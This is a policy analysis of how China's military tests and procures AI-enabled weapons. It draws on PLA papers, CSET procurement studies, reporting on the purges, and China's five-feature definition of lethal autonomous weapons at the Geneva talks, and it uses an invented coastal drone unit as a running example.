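The PLA does not test AI-enabled weapons for safety. Wang Zhi (2019), in *国外电子战装备作战试验的发展及启示*, studied how foreign militaries test electronic-warfare equipment. Wang, who worked at the PLA's Unit 91776, defined operational tests as those held in near-combat conditions against an opponent, and wrote that they were shifting from single items of equipment towards whole operational systems. Wang's recommendations for China covered most of what makes up a testing programme: theory, regulations, management, facilities and staff.

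Later papers use digital methods. In *Digital equipment testing in the context of IT-based warfare* (2024), Zhong, Zhang and Wu of the PLA's Unit 63966 divide a test into subsystems and build digital models of the terrain and other conditions. They then check the models through repeated modelling, testing and verification. They tried this on one piece of equipment and report that it was quicker, cheaper and easier than trials with real hardware.

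A simulation like theirs could supply the 3,000 trials the coastal unit needs. But its results depend on its makers' assumptions, and if nobody has modelled a sleeping crew, testers will learn no more about that danger from 3,000 runs than from 300. Zhong and colleagues were also writing about digital equipment in informatized war, and such equipment need not be autonomous.

Two papers deal with intelligent weapons by name. *Construction of Intelligent Equipment Capability Evaluation System* (Peng, Ni and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for evaluating what such equipment can do. *Exploration of the Development Trend of Software Support in Intelligent Weapon Systems* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that software support now determines how well these weapons fight. It recommends managing the software throughout its life with a digital twin, a computer model kept matched to the real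 system.

These researchers write mostly about capability, cost and combat effectiveness. A weapon's makers can test all three thoroughly without learning how often it attacks the wrong people. The PLA may study that question and keep the results to itself, so a handful of papers can't show that it ignores the issue. They do show that Chinese research on testing doesn't necessarily address safety.

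Sheng, Liang and Song come closer to addressing safety. They write that an army may not notice a misjudgment in time or find the cause of a failure quickly, because even developers can't fully explain an AI system's results. They propose verifying a system throughout its life, setting standards for its stability, and making stability test results a condition for putting it into use. Engineers would build the software so that someone could trace how it arrived at an output. The safeguards also include the human review points and the return to human judgment when confidence is low.

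Developers would test the coastal unit's image software before delivery and keep checking it afterwards. The drones could not fly until the results met the standard. If a drone still attacked a fishing boat, investigators could trace the error to the way the software compared hulls, which might help protect other crews.

The writers don't define "stability" (稳定性). A drone that attacks every matching boat with nobody visible on deck is behaving stably, so unless the standard also counts wrong attacks, the software could pass and still kill the fishermen. The writers also don't say whether a wartime update has to pass the tests again. Retesting would limit how fast the force can learn to how fast its testers can work, but without it, the results would cover only the version that the force had when the war began.

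The writers are more specific about the network. An enemy might feed false data to the AI models, attack the command links or design inputs that fool the sensors. A failure at one node could then spread through the automated decisions of the others until the whole system collapses. Their remedies include connecting nodes in a mesh instead of a line, splitting functions such as sensing and strike into modules that work on different platforms, and using AI to quickly detect and isolate faults.

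Modules would make testing easier because testers could recheck only the module that changed and its links. In the coastal unit, a change to one component would mean rechecking at most 49 pairs instead of 1,225. A mesh makes testing harder because it adds links, and the fault-detecting software is another component to test.

### Is the testing weak in practice?

The best evidence on whether the PLA tests AI-enabled weapons for safety comes from Chinese experts. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Bresnick (2024) searched a Chinese academic database for articles from 2020 to 2022 whose titles and abstracts combined terms for AI with terms for weapons, deterrence or strategic stability. Bresnick read the 130 relevant articles in full and concentrated on 59 that discuss obstacles to military AI. PLA officers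 or researchers wrote 20 of these, people at defence companies and institutes 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. Most of the remaining 11 gave no affiliation. More than three-quarters of the 59 appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other parts of the government.

Some authors complain that China lacks standards for testing intelligent weapons. Some have also complained that developers were building uncrewed boats and submarines without robust standards. Others write that no one can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, that trials are expensive and can be dangerous, and that a system's intelligence is hard to measure.

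The experts' worries about data also apply to testing, because testers need realistic examples with known correct answers. China has not fought a war in over four decades, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. Even data from a real battle would be hard to label correctly, because the enemy tries to deceive. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some military data exist on paper and are seldom digitised. Others noted that military ships are hard to tell from civilian ones in crowded waters, which is the same problem the coastal unit has.

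Several authors want device makers, network suppliers and users to test their own products rigorously before anyone links them. Bresnick adds that testers have to try a drone alone and then in a swarm. The coastal unit would need 50 tests for its parts alone, plus tests of the pairs. Bresnick considers the lack of robust standards and testing resources among the most serious threats to the PLA's plans for future war.

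The study can't show how common these worries are. Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discuss obstacles, and a search for weapons and deterrence could easily miss engineers' papers on test methods. The study also counted recommendations as signs of weakness, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. That is a sensible way to read Chinese authors, but an author who asks for a standard set of test data may already have a poor one or may have none. Bresnick warns that the authors' perceptions may not match reality, since many had no access to secret work.

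Most of the period the study covers came before the PLA's current testing regulations. According to CGTN's *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military equipment experiment, assessment* (2022), these took effect on 10 February 2022. Their 56 articles set out the tasks, contents and management of testing, and serve as the "fundamental rule" for it. Grevatt (2022), writing for the defence publisher Janes, described their purpose as improving the capability of Chinese-made equipment. Neither account mentions AI, though rules for all military equipment would presumably apply to an AI-enabled drone.

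A second set of rules, in force since 1 March 2025, covers equipment research. Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025) lists quality control, acceptance procedures, and "safety and confidentiality" among the subjects the rules cover. The usual Chinese word for safety, *anquan* (安全), also means security, so next to "confidentiality" it may refer more to guarding secrets than to preventing accidents. The rules also call for efficiency and low costs, which could discourage long trials.

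A 2023 military standard, GJB 3677B-2023, governs how PLA representatives inspect equipment that the PLA has bought or had repaired. It replaces earlier standards dating back to 1997. If a contract requires a drone to recognise 95 per cent of the boats in a test set, an inspector can confirm that it does. But if the test set contains no fishing boats with their crews below deck, a drone that misidentifies such boats can still pass.

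Ordinary weapons may have the opposite problem of too much paperwork. Shi, Yu and colleagues at a Chinese ship-design institute write in *Exploration and Application of Armaments Test Standard Information Management Mode* that test standards are becoming more complex, and they call developing them a "common problem" for troops, builders and designers. This doesn't contradict the authors Bresnick cites, because the PLA has had decades to write standards for ships and guns and much less time to write them for machine learning.

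Reports of actual tests are scarce, so it is hard to tell how well the rules are carried out. The Libyan news site Ean Libya reported that the National University of Defense Technology compared its "digital chief of staff" with five officers in a simulated landing. The software reportedly made decisions 43 per cent faster and stayed more than 90 per cent accurate under heavy jamming. The account is second-hand, and five officers are too few to support much of a conclusion. If the figures are right, the software may still have been wrong in nearly one case in ten, and it matters a great deal whether those errors would have caused a few minutes' delay or the loss of a company of soldiers.

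A PLA Daily article of 18 May 2026, as summarised by the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, complained that some units don't trust their intelligent systems, or store them like treasure instead of using them. The PLA Daily contributor blamed a lack of training and study, and gave no figure for how many units were affected. Crews might also distrust a machine because nobody has shown them how often it fails, but that is a guess. Whatever the reason, testers can't learn from equipment that units leave in storage.

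Weak testing is therefore plausible, at least up to 2022, but most of the evidence is testimony from people who were arguing for improvements. Short deadlines for prototypes in PLA procurement suggest haste, though prototypes are not yet in service. The difficulty extends beyond China. Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* that the Pentagon was still looking for a system to test AI models.

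### What can outsiders see?

Outsiders know that testing rules exist, when they took effect and roughly what they cover. They can also read parts of the inspection standard and many research papers. But the announcement of the 2022 regulations does not specify how many trials a drone needs, what error rate it may have, or who can refuse to accept it. Kania wrote before this announcement that the PLA had published nothing about its testing practices, and the announcement has added very little to what foreigners know about them.

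Stokes told the US congressional commission in 2024 that China's military uses of AI were "still shrouded in secrecy", and that there was little open information about which AI systems the PLA had fielded. He added that tools such as satellite imagery make it easier to observe hardware than software. For example, a satellite image of a new drone test range wouldn't show which boats the drones' software had learned to recognise.

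The best supported of the three claims is that outsiders can't see how well the PLA tests, which makes the claim about weak testing very hard to settle. A military would want to hide a dangerous fault in its drones from an enemy, or the fact that it had never looked for faults. The PLA's silence fits either case, so critics can't treat it as proof that the trials don't happen, but it also gives foreign governments no reason to trust the PLA's testing.

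Bresnick suggests that China and the United States could discuss standards for testing military AI, even if binding agreements are out of reach. Each side could then explain, without sharing its test results, how it decides that a system is ready. Outsiders would still not know the coastal drones' error rate, but they could learn whether the drones had to be tested on a boat with nobody on deck.

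## What do procurement, exercises and fielded systems show?

Tenders, parades and exercises are better evidence of what the PLA is doing than articles are, but they prove different things. A tender shows that some office wanted a product. A parade or demonstration shows that somebody built one and that it moved or worked in front of an audience. An exercise shows that a unit has used it against some kind of opponent. A system is in service only when ordinary units have it, maintain it and would take it to war. Parts of the same weapon can be at different stages, since a drone may be in service for years before anyone finishes the software meant to recognise its targets.

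### Nine thousand requests

In the CSET study *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 requests for proposals that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keywords and a language model to select these requests from a larger collection of procurement documents, and the model also translated them. They then read a large subset themselves and consulted the original Chinese.

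The figure of 9,000 is a count of documents, not AI systems. The definition of "AI-related" also covers data labelling and specialised chips, and some documents announce only that the PLA intends to buy something. Probasco and colleagues don't count requests by task because many are too vague to classify.

The study concentrates on command, communications, cyber operations, reconnaissance and targeting, which make up most of what PLA theorists call an operational system. The table sorts some of the requests under the five components Engstrom describes, a classification Probasco and colleagues do not use.

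| Component | Examples of what the PLA requested |
|---|---|
| Command | Control of more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles; planning aids for commanders responding to major events |
| Reconnaissance and intelligence | Software that combines sonar, satellite and video data to find ships and submarines; algorithms that work out a satellite's orbit |
| Firepower strike | Better homing for torpedoes; help for missiles in telling targets from background clutter; damage assessment from drone images |
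| Information confrontation | Interference with satellite signals; tools that hunt for intruders on a network; a library of material for deepfakes (convincing faked video and audio) |
| Support | Forecasts of tides, fog and solar storms; storage for ocean data; network maintenance |

The PLA is trying to buy every part of the system of systems, including the software that connects the parts. Many of its requests are for ways to merge data from different sensors, and it has shown a persistent interest in finding American ships and submarines. This fits the theory of systems confrontation, but it doesn't show that the theory caused the purchases, since other militaries also want software that combines sensor data to track ships.

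Most of the requests have small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months. None is for a major weapon system. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA is trying out prototypes, perhaps with low expectations for each, and wants to reach companies outside the traditional defence industry. Many requests still exclude firms that have operated for less than three years, which keeps out some of the newcomers the PLA might want.

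The study can't show which proposals worked or which products the PLA adopted. It also leaves out secret purchases, which may include the most important ones. The documents are no longer online and the study omits references to them, so other researchers will find it hard to check the wording, though they can ask for the sources.

### Do the requests mention human control or reliability?

None of the requests that Probasco and colleagues quote requires a person to approve an attack or to be able to cancel one. This is only weak support for critics, because the study leaves most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles, where such a clause would matter most, to later work. Many of the requests it does cover are for "decision support", which implies that somebody other than the system decides.

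The buyer that asked for control of more than 80 aircraft presumably expects many operators, orders that cover whole groups, or aircraft that do a good deal by themselves. The study doesn't give the number of operators, but if one person had to approve an action by each of 80 aircraft, at 30 seconds per approval, a single round would take 40 minutes.

Reliability requirements appear mostly in requests for ordinary equipment. One request specifies communications with "high reliability". Some requests for security cameras specify an "erroneous capture rate" below one in ten million, or up to 97 per cent accuracy in identifying a person photographed from the side. At 97 per cent accuracy, a camera that photographed 2,000 people in a day would make 60 mistakes. A guard at a barracks gate can correct those mistakes by asking for a pass, but nobody can undo a drone strike on a wrongly identified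 boat.

Another request, for a system to detect deepfakes, lists four detection models and three benchmark datasets, which are collections of examples with known answers. So at least one PLA office wanted to buy a way to test a product along with the product itself. The study has too little information on weapons to show whether offices that buy drones do the same.

The short deadlines would be a problem if the PLA put the results straight into service. In three months, testers working through one pair of components a day would check about 90 of the coastal unit's 1,225 pairs. That may be enough for a prototype that won't be used in combat. The study contains no evidence that the PLA has skipped the later trials.

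### Demonstrations in a parade and a simulator

On 3 September 2025 the PLA paraded uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles, boats and large underwater vehicles through Beijing. The parade showed that the vehicles existed and that the leadership wanted foreigners to see them. But spectators could not tell whether the drones could recognise an enemy boat in fog, or whether they would attack without permission.

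The PLA has also asked for commercial language models, and some of the requests in the CSET study are for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had unveiled a combat-support vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology. Reuters also described patents, research papers and tenders for other military uses, but could not establish that all the products had been built. The vehicle counts as a demonstration, while most of the other examples are requests or research. A language model in the vehicle might only plan routes or answer the crew's questions, rather than choose targets.

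The National University of Defense Technology's "digital chief of staff", reported in April 2026, is also a demonstration, but only in simulation, where it did the work of a battalion's staff. If the reported 43 per cent gain in speed means that it took 43 per cent less time, a ten-minute decision would take just under six minutes. But a simulator supplies its own data, while a battalion on a beach would have to supply the software with radio reports from tired troops and data from whatever sensors still worked. Saving four minutes would also matter little if the missiles belonged to another service whose headquarters took an hour to reply.

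### Exercises and moving targets

The PLA appears to have trouble with that last kind of coordination. In *Peace Disease*, a November study of PLA readiness for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) expect the PLA to find joint operations difficult in a major war. They think it could also have serious difficulty with "dynamic targeting", or quickly finding, attacking and assessing targets that nobody planned for in advance. War on the Rocks, an American national-security magazine, reported in January 2026 that the Pentagon had made a similar judgment, that China would struggle to coordinate strikes and damage assessment between its services in the time available.

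This matters for systems confrontation because it depends on striking again before the enemy recovers. In the earlier example of the island's relay station, the two-hour gap before the second strike could arise just because the air force and missile force need that long to agree that the first relay is gone and the spare is working.

*China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* (Ma, 2026) reports that people interviewed for the CSIS study also thought China's air force was far better at hitting stationary targets than mobile ones. The defenders could exploit this weakness by putting the relay on a lorry. It may also explain why the PLA wants software for tracking moving objects, though the software won't help much if the report is still held up in another service's headquarters.

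A military would find such problems in exercises, but Chinese exercises may hide them. According to Ma, the study describes many exercises as scripted, predictable or too easy, and some training as falsified. One Chinese scholar quoted in the study complained of an "insufficient 'smell of gunpowder' in training". Chinese studies have called heavily scripted pilot training "nanny-style", and a single mistake can end a pilot's career. If everyone knows from the script where the enemy ship will be, the exercise can't test whether software would have found it.

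Jones and colleagues looked for weaknesses to balance studies that dwell on China's strengths. They interviewed military operators and officials from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan, many of whom had dealt with the PLA at sea, in the air or on land. These people can judge how Chinese pilots fly but haven't worked inside a Chinese command post, so the study's findings on targeting are informed estimates. The findings agree with the PLA's own complaints about its training, and with RAND's earlier judgment that the PLA's concepts for attacking an enemy system were at an early stage. The study also acknowledges that the PLA has improved in almost every area, including by establishing standing joint commands, and expects that the American military would also face serious challenges in a war with another major power.

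### Can software make up for inexperienced officers?

In March 2026 Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul used the procurement requests to argue in *Foreign Affairs* that intelligentization was further along than most observers assumed. According to Lim's summary, they also argued that China's leaders do not fully trust the military chain of command. Leaders may therefore look to AI to compensate for an officer corps that the article calls "weak and inexperienced".

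The requests show that the PLA is experimenting a great deal, but on their own they do not fully support the first claim. In their CSET study a month earlier, the same three researchers wrote that they could not tell how successfully the PLA was adopting the technology. The second claim is about motive, and no request quoted in the study gives distrust of officers as a reason for buying software. The distrust itself is easier to document because Xi has removed many senior officers.

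*The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) aims to assess the removals of senior Chinese officers systematically. Lendon and McCarthy (2026) report its main figures in *Scale of Xi's military purges could hinder China's ability to fight*. Xi's government had officially purged 36 generals and lieutenant generals since 2022, and another 65 officers were missing or possibly purged. Counting posts that lost more than one holder, the removals affected 52 per cent of the PLA's 176 top positions.

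The Central Military Commission normally has seven members. In January 2026 investigators began investigating Zhang Youxia, its senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint operations. That left Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a discipline specialist who, according to Lim, has never commanded troops in the field. Lim wrote in August that a single meeting of the Party's Central Committee could fill the commission, and that Xi seemed willing to tolerate the vacancies.

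The Central Committee then met for four days in late October. It promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership body, but the commission still had only two members afterwards, according to Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?*. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) also describes him as the commission's only remaining general, so Lim's reading of Xi has held up so far.

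The commands below are recovering somewhat. In August the Singaporean broadcaster CNA (not the American research organisation of that name) reported that new full generals had taken over key commands, while many other posts had acting or unconfirmed holders (*What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild*, 2026). By early November observers had identified the new theatre commanders from their insignia and seats at the October meeting, according to The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026).

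The purges may already have slowed the PLA. Bonny Lin of CSIS pointed out that the PLA took 19 and 12 days to mount two exercises around Taiwan in 2025, compared with four days for one in 2024. Three exercises are a very small sample, and politicians may have caused some of the delay by waiting for a better moment. But in all three cases, people spent the time making decisions and preparations, which faster targeting software would not have shortened.

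Lim accepts that the PLA is prototyping AI quickly, but doubts that software can replace the missing commanders. His first reason is that the PLA's own newspaper rejects the idea by repeatedly assuring readers that the commander has final authority. Lim argues that if Xi is using AI as a substitute for commanders, he is imposing it on an institution that has publicly opposed this for years.

This reply answers only part of the *Foreign Affairs* argument. A new theatre commander could keep all his formal authority and still follow the software's advice nearly every time, because he lacks the experience to spot its mistakes. This would be consistent with the PLA Daily's principle, and the software would make up for his weakness, as the three researchers suggest.

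### False reports and the software that reads them

Lim's second reason, that frightened officers' false reports will distort the output of software that relies on them, is stronger. Suppose a brigade has 60 working vehicles but reports 90. A planning program that uses the reported figure will send the brigade to hold a road that requires 80 vehicles.

The leadership knows that units do this. Lim points out that in late 2025 the Central Military Commission included warnings about "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results" in new disciplinary rules. Lim also found the phrase "data fabrication" (数据造假) in the PLA Daily six times in all of 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. Some 340 of the newspaper's articles since 2018 have linked AI to the quality or management of data. One problem they describe is a model that fires at secondary targets because its training data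 was skewed.

The newspaper doesn't mention the purges as a cause of bad data. This may be only because nobody can publish the connection, but Lim adds that the institution may not have recognised it. He thinks open sources can't settle which explanation is right. Even if censorship were the only reason, he argues, it would do harm by preventing officers from naming the problem and working on it openly.

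He expects systems that learn mainly from sensors to escape most of this. A drone's camera takes the same picture of a boat whether or not the local commander is afraid of Xi, but people still choose and label the training examples, maintain the sensors and report the results of trials. Jones and colleagues list fabricated maintenance books and falsified evaluation reports among the possible effects of corruption. In the coastal unit, a technician might record that the radar's clock is correct without checking it, and a test officer might omit the one trial in which a drone attacked a fishing boat. The drones' safety record would then be misleading even though their pictures were accurate.

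So Lim's distinction holds for a system's daily inputs, but less well for its testing. He also argues from incentives, without identifying a military AI system that has failed because of a false report, though the PLA would be unlikely to publish such a case.

### How much of the network exists?

Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026) reports that Xi, at a Politburo study session on 30 July 2026, called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for work on the network information system, in order to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". Xinhua's Chinese text uses *tixi* for "system" and 逐步构建, meaning "build step by step", for "gradually establish". This wording suggests that Xi does not think his forces have such a system yet.

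In the same speech, Xi called combat capability the basic aim of military modernization and the standard for testing it. The published summary does not mention human control of weapons, so critics could fairly quote this statement. But it is a short summary of a speech on all of defence policy, and it omits many other things the PLA does.

Xi also wanted what Xinhua's English report calls "rigorous combat-oriented test and evaluation". The Chinese (搞好实战化检验评估) is milder and means only that the PLA should do such checking well. The phrase comes between mentions of integrating combat capabilities and training troops, so it may refer to inspecting units as much as to testing equipment. A brigade could pass such an inspection even if no one had measured how often its drones mistake a fishing boat for an enemy.

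The older parts of the network are in service, including more than 400 naval ships, stealth fighters, long-range missiles and standing joint commands. The PLA has also shown uncrewed vehicles and tested staff software in a simulator. The software that would combine sensor data, find the enemy's weak points and reassign weapons within minutes is known mostly from procurement requests, and the human coordination it would depend on appears slow. Public evidence therefore shows parts of the network and some ordinary links between them, but not the integrated network the texts describe.

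That could change faster than the PLA's command problems suggest. *Xi’s military purge ‘creating serious gaps in command’* (Torode, 2026) reports that the International Institute for Strategic Studies found "serious deficiencies" in the PLA's command structure in February 2026, in its annual survey, *The Military Balance*. But the institute called the effects of the purges temporary and expected modernization to continue at speed. The CSET requests date from 2023 and 2024, and most had deadlines of months, so the PLA has had time to discard many of those prototypes and buy better ones.

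## How does the doctrine fit China's position on autonomous weapons?

Chinese diplomats have called since 2018 for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, while PLA writers look forward to forces that decide and learn by themselves. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because China would ban only weapons so extreme that hardly any military would want one. They conflict more over the weapons China calls acceptable. China wrote in 2022 that people must be able to suspend these weapons at any time, which is impossible if jamming has cut the radio link.

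The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. The 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. In 2016 they set up a group of government experts on autonomous weapons, and China has explained its position mainly to that group.

### Five features

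China listed the features of the weapons it had in mind in April 2018, and repeated the list in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). The 2022 list runs as follows:

1. Lethality: the weapon carries enough payload to kill.
2. Autonomy: from the start of its task to the end, nobody intervenes or controls the weapon.
3. Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
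4. Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution: it learns by itself from its environment and expands its functions and abilities beyond what people expect.

Lawfare, an American website on national-security law, quotes passages from the 2018 paper that closely match the text from four years later, except that the fourth feature in 2018 was "indiscriminate effect".

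China's proposal for dealing with these weapons changed more. According to Lawfare, the 2018 paper did not support a ban, but the Chinese delegation called for one a few days later. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2018) reported that when it asked what the ban would cover, the delegation said use, but not development or production. Such a ban would still allow countries to build and stockpile the weapons.

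In a 2022 written proposal, China suggested a legal instrument, modeled on the convention's protocol on blinding lasers, to prohibit weapons "with all of the five characteristics". The laser protocol forbids use and transfer but not development, so a ban that copied it closely would still allow development, as China's 2018 position did.

### Which weapons would the ban cover?

A weapon with only four of the five features would not be banned. The table applies the test to the ship's gun described earlier, the invented coastal unit's drones and a few other weapons.

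| Weapon | Lethal | No human control | Nobody can stop it | Kills regardless of target | Evolves | Banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun firing by itself, with an officer at the console | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Coastal drone, radio link working | Yes | Arguable | No | No | No | No |
| Coastal drone, radio link jammed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Jammed drone that has taught itself tactics nobody foresaw | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
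| Buried landmine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Drone that nobody can recall, attacks anything that moves and learns in unforeseen ways | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The jammed drone could still kill the fishermen asleep below deck if it misidentified their boat. But it compares the hull with a known type and checks for people before it attacks, so it doesn't kill regardless of target.

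The landmine has every feature except evolution. China would probably classify it as automatic rather than autonomous, since the 2022 paper calls on the experts to distinguish the two, and mines have their own protocol. The example still shows how much the evolution requirement excludes. A flying version that attacked anyone it met but never learned would not meet the test.

Only the last drone falls under the ban, and it would be as dangerous to the PLA as to the enemy, because it would also attack Chinese patrol boats and nobody could call it back. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, so the ban would add little to them, and the PLA would give up almost nothing by accepting it.

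Other governments have proposed bans with fewer conditions. In 2022 Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden suggested outlawing lethal systems that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, according to *CCW Report*, a record of the talks by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Such systems would be banned even if they were not indiscriminate and did not evolve. But this proposal is also narrower than it sounds, since a government could say that any drone an officer launches is within a chain of command. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. Its ban would probably cover the drone with self-taught tactics, but perhaps not the ordinary coastal drone, which is allowed to attack only uncrewed boats.

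### The weapons in between

China wants to regulate "acceptable" autonomous weapons instead of banning them. These weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control and comply with the laws of war, and people must be able to suspend them at any time.

The last condition is stricter than critics usually acknowledge. The coastal drones meet it while the link works, because the commander can recall them. Once the enemy jams the link, nobody can suspend them, so a drone that goes on attacking is no longer "acceptable". It has only three of the five features of an "unacceptable" weapon, so it doesn't belong in that category either. China asked governments to sort autonomous weapons into these two categories, but its definitions leave a wide gap between them, which includes the weapons a military is likely to want in a war with heavy jamming.

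In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, interprets the position as more permissive. He argues that any weapon lacking even one of the five features can be autonomous as long as there is "appropriate" human involvement, and that this resembles supervision on the loop more than human approval of each attack. He is right that China does not ask for approval of each attack, but it doesn't clearly ask for supervision either. For example, a commander who can recall a drone by radio can suspend it "at any time", even if the commander isn't monitoring it when it attacks.

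China also wrote in 2022 that each country should choose its own measures according to its national situation. The PLA could therefore decide what a drone does when it loses its link, without foreign inspection. China is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges it to review whether new weapons are lawful. Mako notes that China reveals very little about those reviews, and that other major powers are not much more open.

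### Why support a ban on so little?

Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, trace China's position to competing ideas about how much control humans should keep and how much autonomy a machine may have. These ideas develop through what people do in four areas: the economy, science and technology, defence, and diplomacy. Because the ideas pull the national position in different directions, China repeatedly supports a legal ban but defines the banned weapons in a way that separates them from the uses of AI it considers beneficial. Passages from the article quoted in the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* call the threshold "extremely high" and report that Chinese delegates deny that the definition is narrow.

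The 2022 paper has traces of all four. It speaks as a diplomat would about protecting civilians and humanitarian concerns. It also warns that general bans might weaken countries' legitimate defence and even their right to use the technology peacefully, which would worry soldiers, engineers and companies. One sentence, which could have come from a PLA journal, gives the main purpose of autonomy as reducing dependence on "human and external resources" and helping a weapon to adapt and survive in battle. Those external resources include the link to headquarters, which a weapon can lose.

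Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations is more suspicious. She described China's stance as "carefully cultivated ambiguity" in The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* (2026). On that view, China is deliberately vague so that it can side with countries that want a treaty without limiting the PLA's options.

Both explanations may be partly true, and the papers alone can't distinguish between them, because a compromise among ministries and a deliberate manoeuvre might lead to the same wording. If the position is a compromise, it could change when one group gains influence, for example if Chinese companies came to fear that foreign buyers would shun them over their military links. If it is a manoeuvre, it will change only when the leadership sees an advantage in a stricter rule. Mako found the five-feature test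 unchanged through the expert group's sessions in 2025. This slightly favours the manoeuvre explanation, although countries also have little reason to revise their papers when negotiations are deadlocked.

### Is "evolution" a contradiction?

PLA writers and Chinese diplomats use similar language about machines that learn. A PLA Daily article of 3 November 2026 defined the wartime evolution of an operational system as the system teaching, organising and updating itself. The system analyses the enemy in real time, absorbs the lessons of combat, makes up for its weaknesses and expands its functions. Nine days later, Sheng, Liang and Song described a last stage of "autonomous evolution" in which people might be out of the loop. The feature China called "evolution" in Geneva also includes a machine learning by itself and expanding its functions.

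The ban would cover a force that evolved in this way only if its weapons also killed indiscriminately and nobody could stop them. Neither article proposes such weapons, and Sheng, Liang and Song's safeguards, including ultimate human control, are meant to prevent them. Their article therefore does not contradict the ban as the 2022 paper words it.

The two texts also describe different things. China's diplomats wrote about a "device" and proposed that the talks concentrate on autonomous platforms with a lethal payload, while the PLA Daily article describes a *tixi*, the whole network. If the coastal unit's learning software runs on a computer at headquarters and sends each drone a fixed list of targets before takeoff, the computer evolves, but the explosives are on the drones, which don't learn. The unit as a whole may then have both features, although no single device does. The more a force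 spreads its functions across a network, the less a definition based on platforms can cover it.

The phrase "exceeding human expectations" is even more open to interpretation. If the software learns overnight to ignore mannequins, its engineers can say they expected this because they asked for it. They wouldn't expect it to also learn to ignore a man sitting very still, but they would call that an error, not a new ability. Nobody has said whose expectations count or who would record them before the fighting. China recognised part of the problem in 2022, when it encouraged more specific criteria for both autonomy and evolution.

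The doctrine is harder to reconcile with the other half of the 2022 paper, which describes an acceptable weapon as one that people can suspend at any time. If people are out of the loop, a weapon may attack before a "stop" command reaches it, even if the command works. A lawyer could argue that people were still able to suspend the weapon at any time, but that would meet the wording of the description without serving its obvious purpose. A jammed drone would not meet even the wording, because it could not receive the command. If the PLA ever adopted the last stage, in which people are out of the loop, China would have to change its description of an acceptable weapon or interpret it very loosely.

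### Nuclear weapons and a shared definition

China has made a firmer statement about nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that the decision to use nuclear weapons should remain under human control. This is a political statement, not a treaty, and neither side can inspect the other's command system. It was also easy for China to accept, because Xi has good reason to keep that decision for himself.

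The statement applies to one decision made by a handful of people, so it doesn't cover a case like the 40 boats at night. Even for nuclear weapons, it leaves open how much a leader may rely on software. If a program falsely reports that enemy missiles are eight minutes away and a president orders a launch, the president has made the decision, but the false report has largely determined it.

In July 2026, Xi said that AI should stay under human control. That same month, he also called for more unmanned technology in the military. These positions are easier to reconcile if human control means setting rules than if it means approving each attack.

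Proposals from Brookings and Tsinghua University in September 2026 also addressed the meaning of "control". In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, an American and a Chinese author discussed steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Tianjiao Jiang called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control".

A shared definition of meaningful human control would be useful only if it settled details that the phrase leaves open. Mako, for example, describes it as "sufficient" human oversight, judgment and accountability over the choice of targets and the attack. One government might consider ten seconds with a cancel button sufficient, while another might require an officer to see each boat, so two governments that accept "sufficient" have agreed on very little. If they wrote down how long the officer has, what the officer can see and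 what a drone does when it loses its link, each would know what the other had promised, but not whether the other had kept its promise.

### What happened in Geneva

China supports a binding treaty in principle. In October 2025, its delegation told a UN committee that China would back negotiations "when the conditions are mature", and that governments should first agree on how to describe the weapons and what the rules would cover. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the remarks as the *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025). A month later, China's *Working paper* (2025) for the weapons convention asked for "substantive progress as soon as possible" but offered no new definition.

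Governments disagree most about how to describe autonomous weapons. If they must all accept a description before treaty talks begin, a country that insists on a narrow one can delay the talks for as long as it likes while sincerely supporting a treaty.

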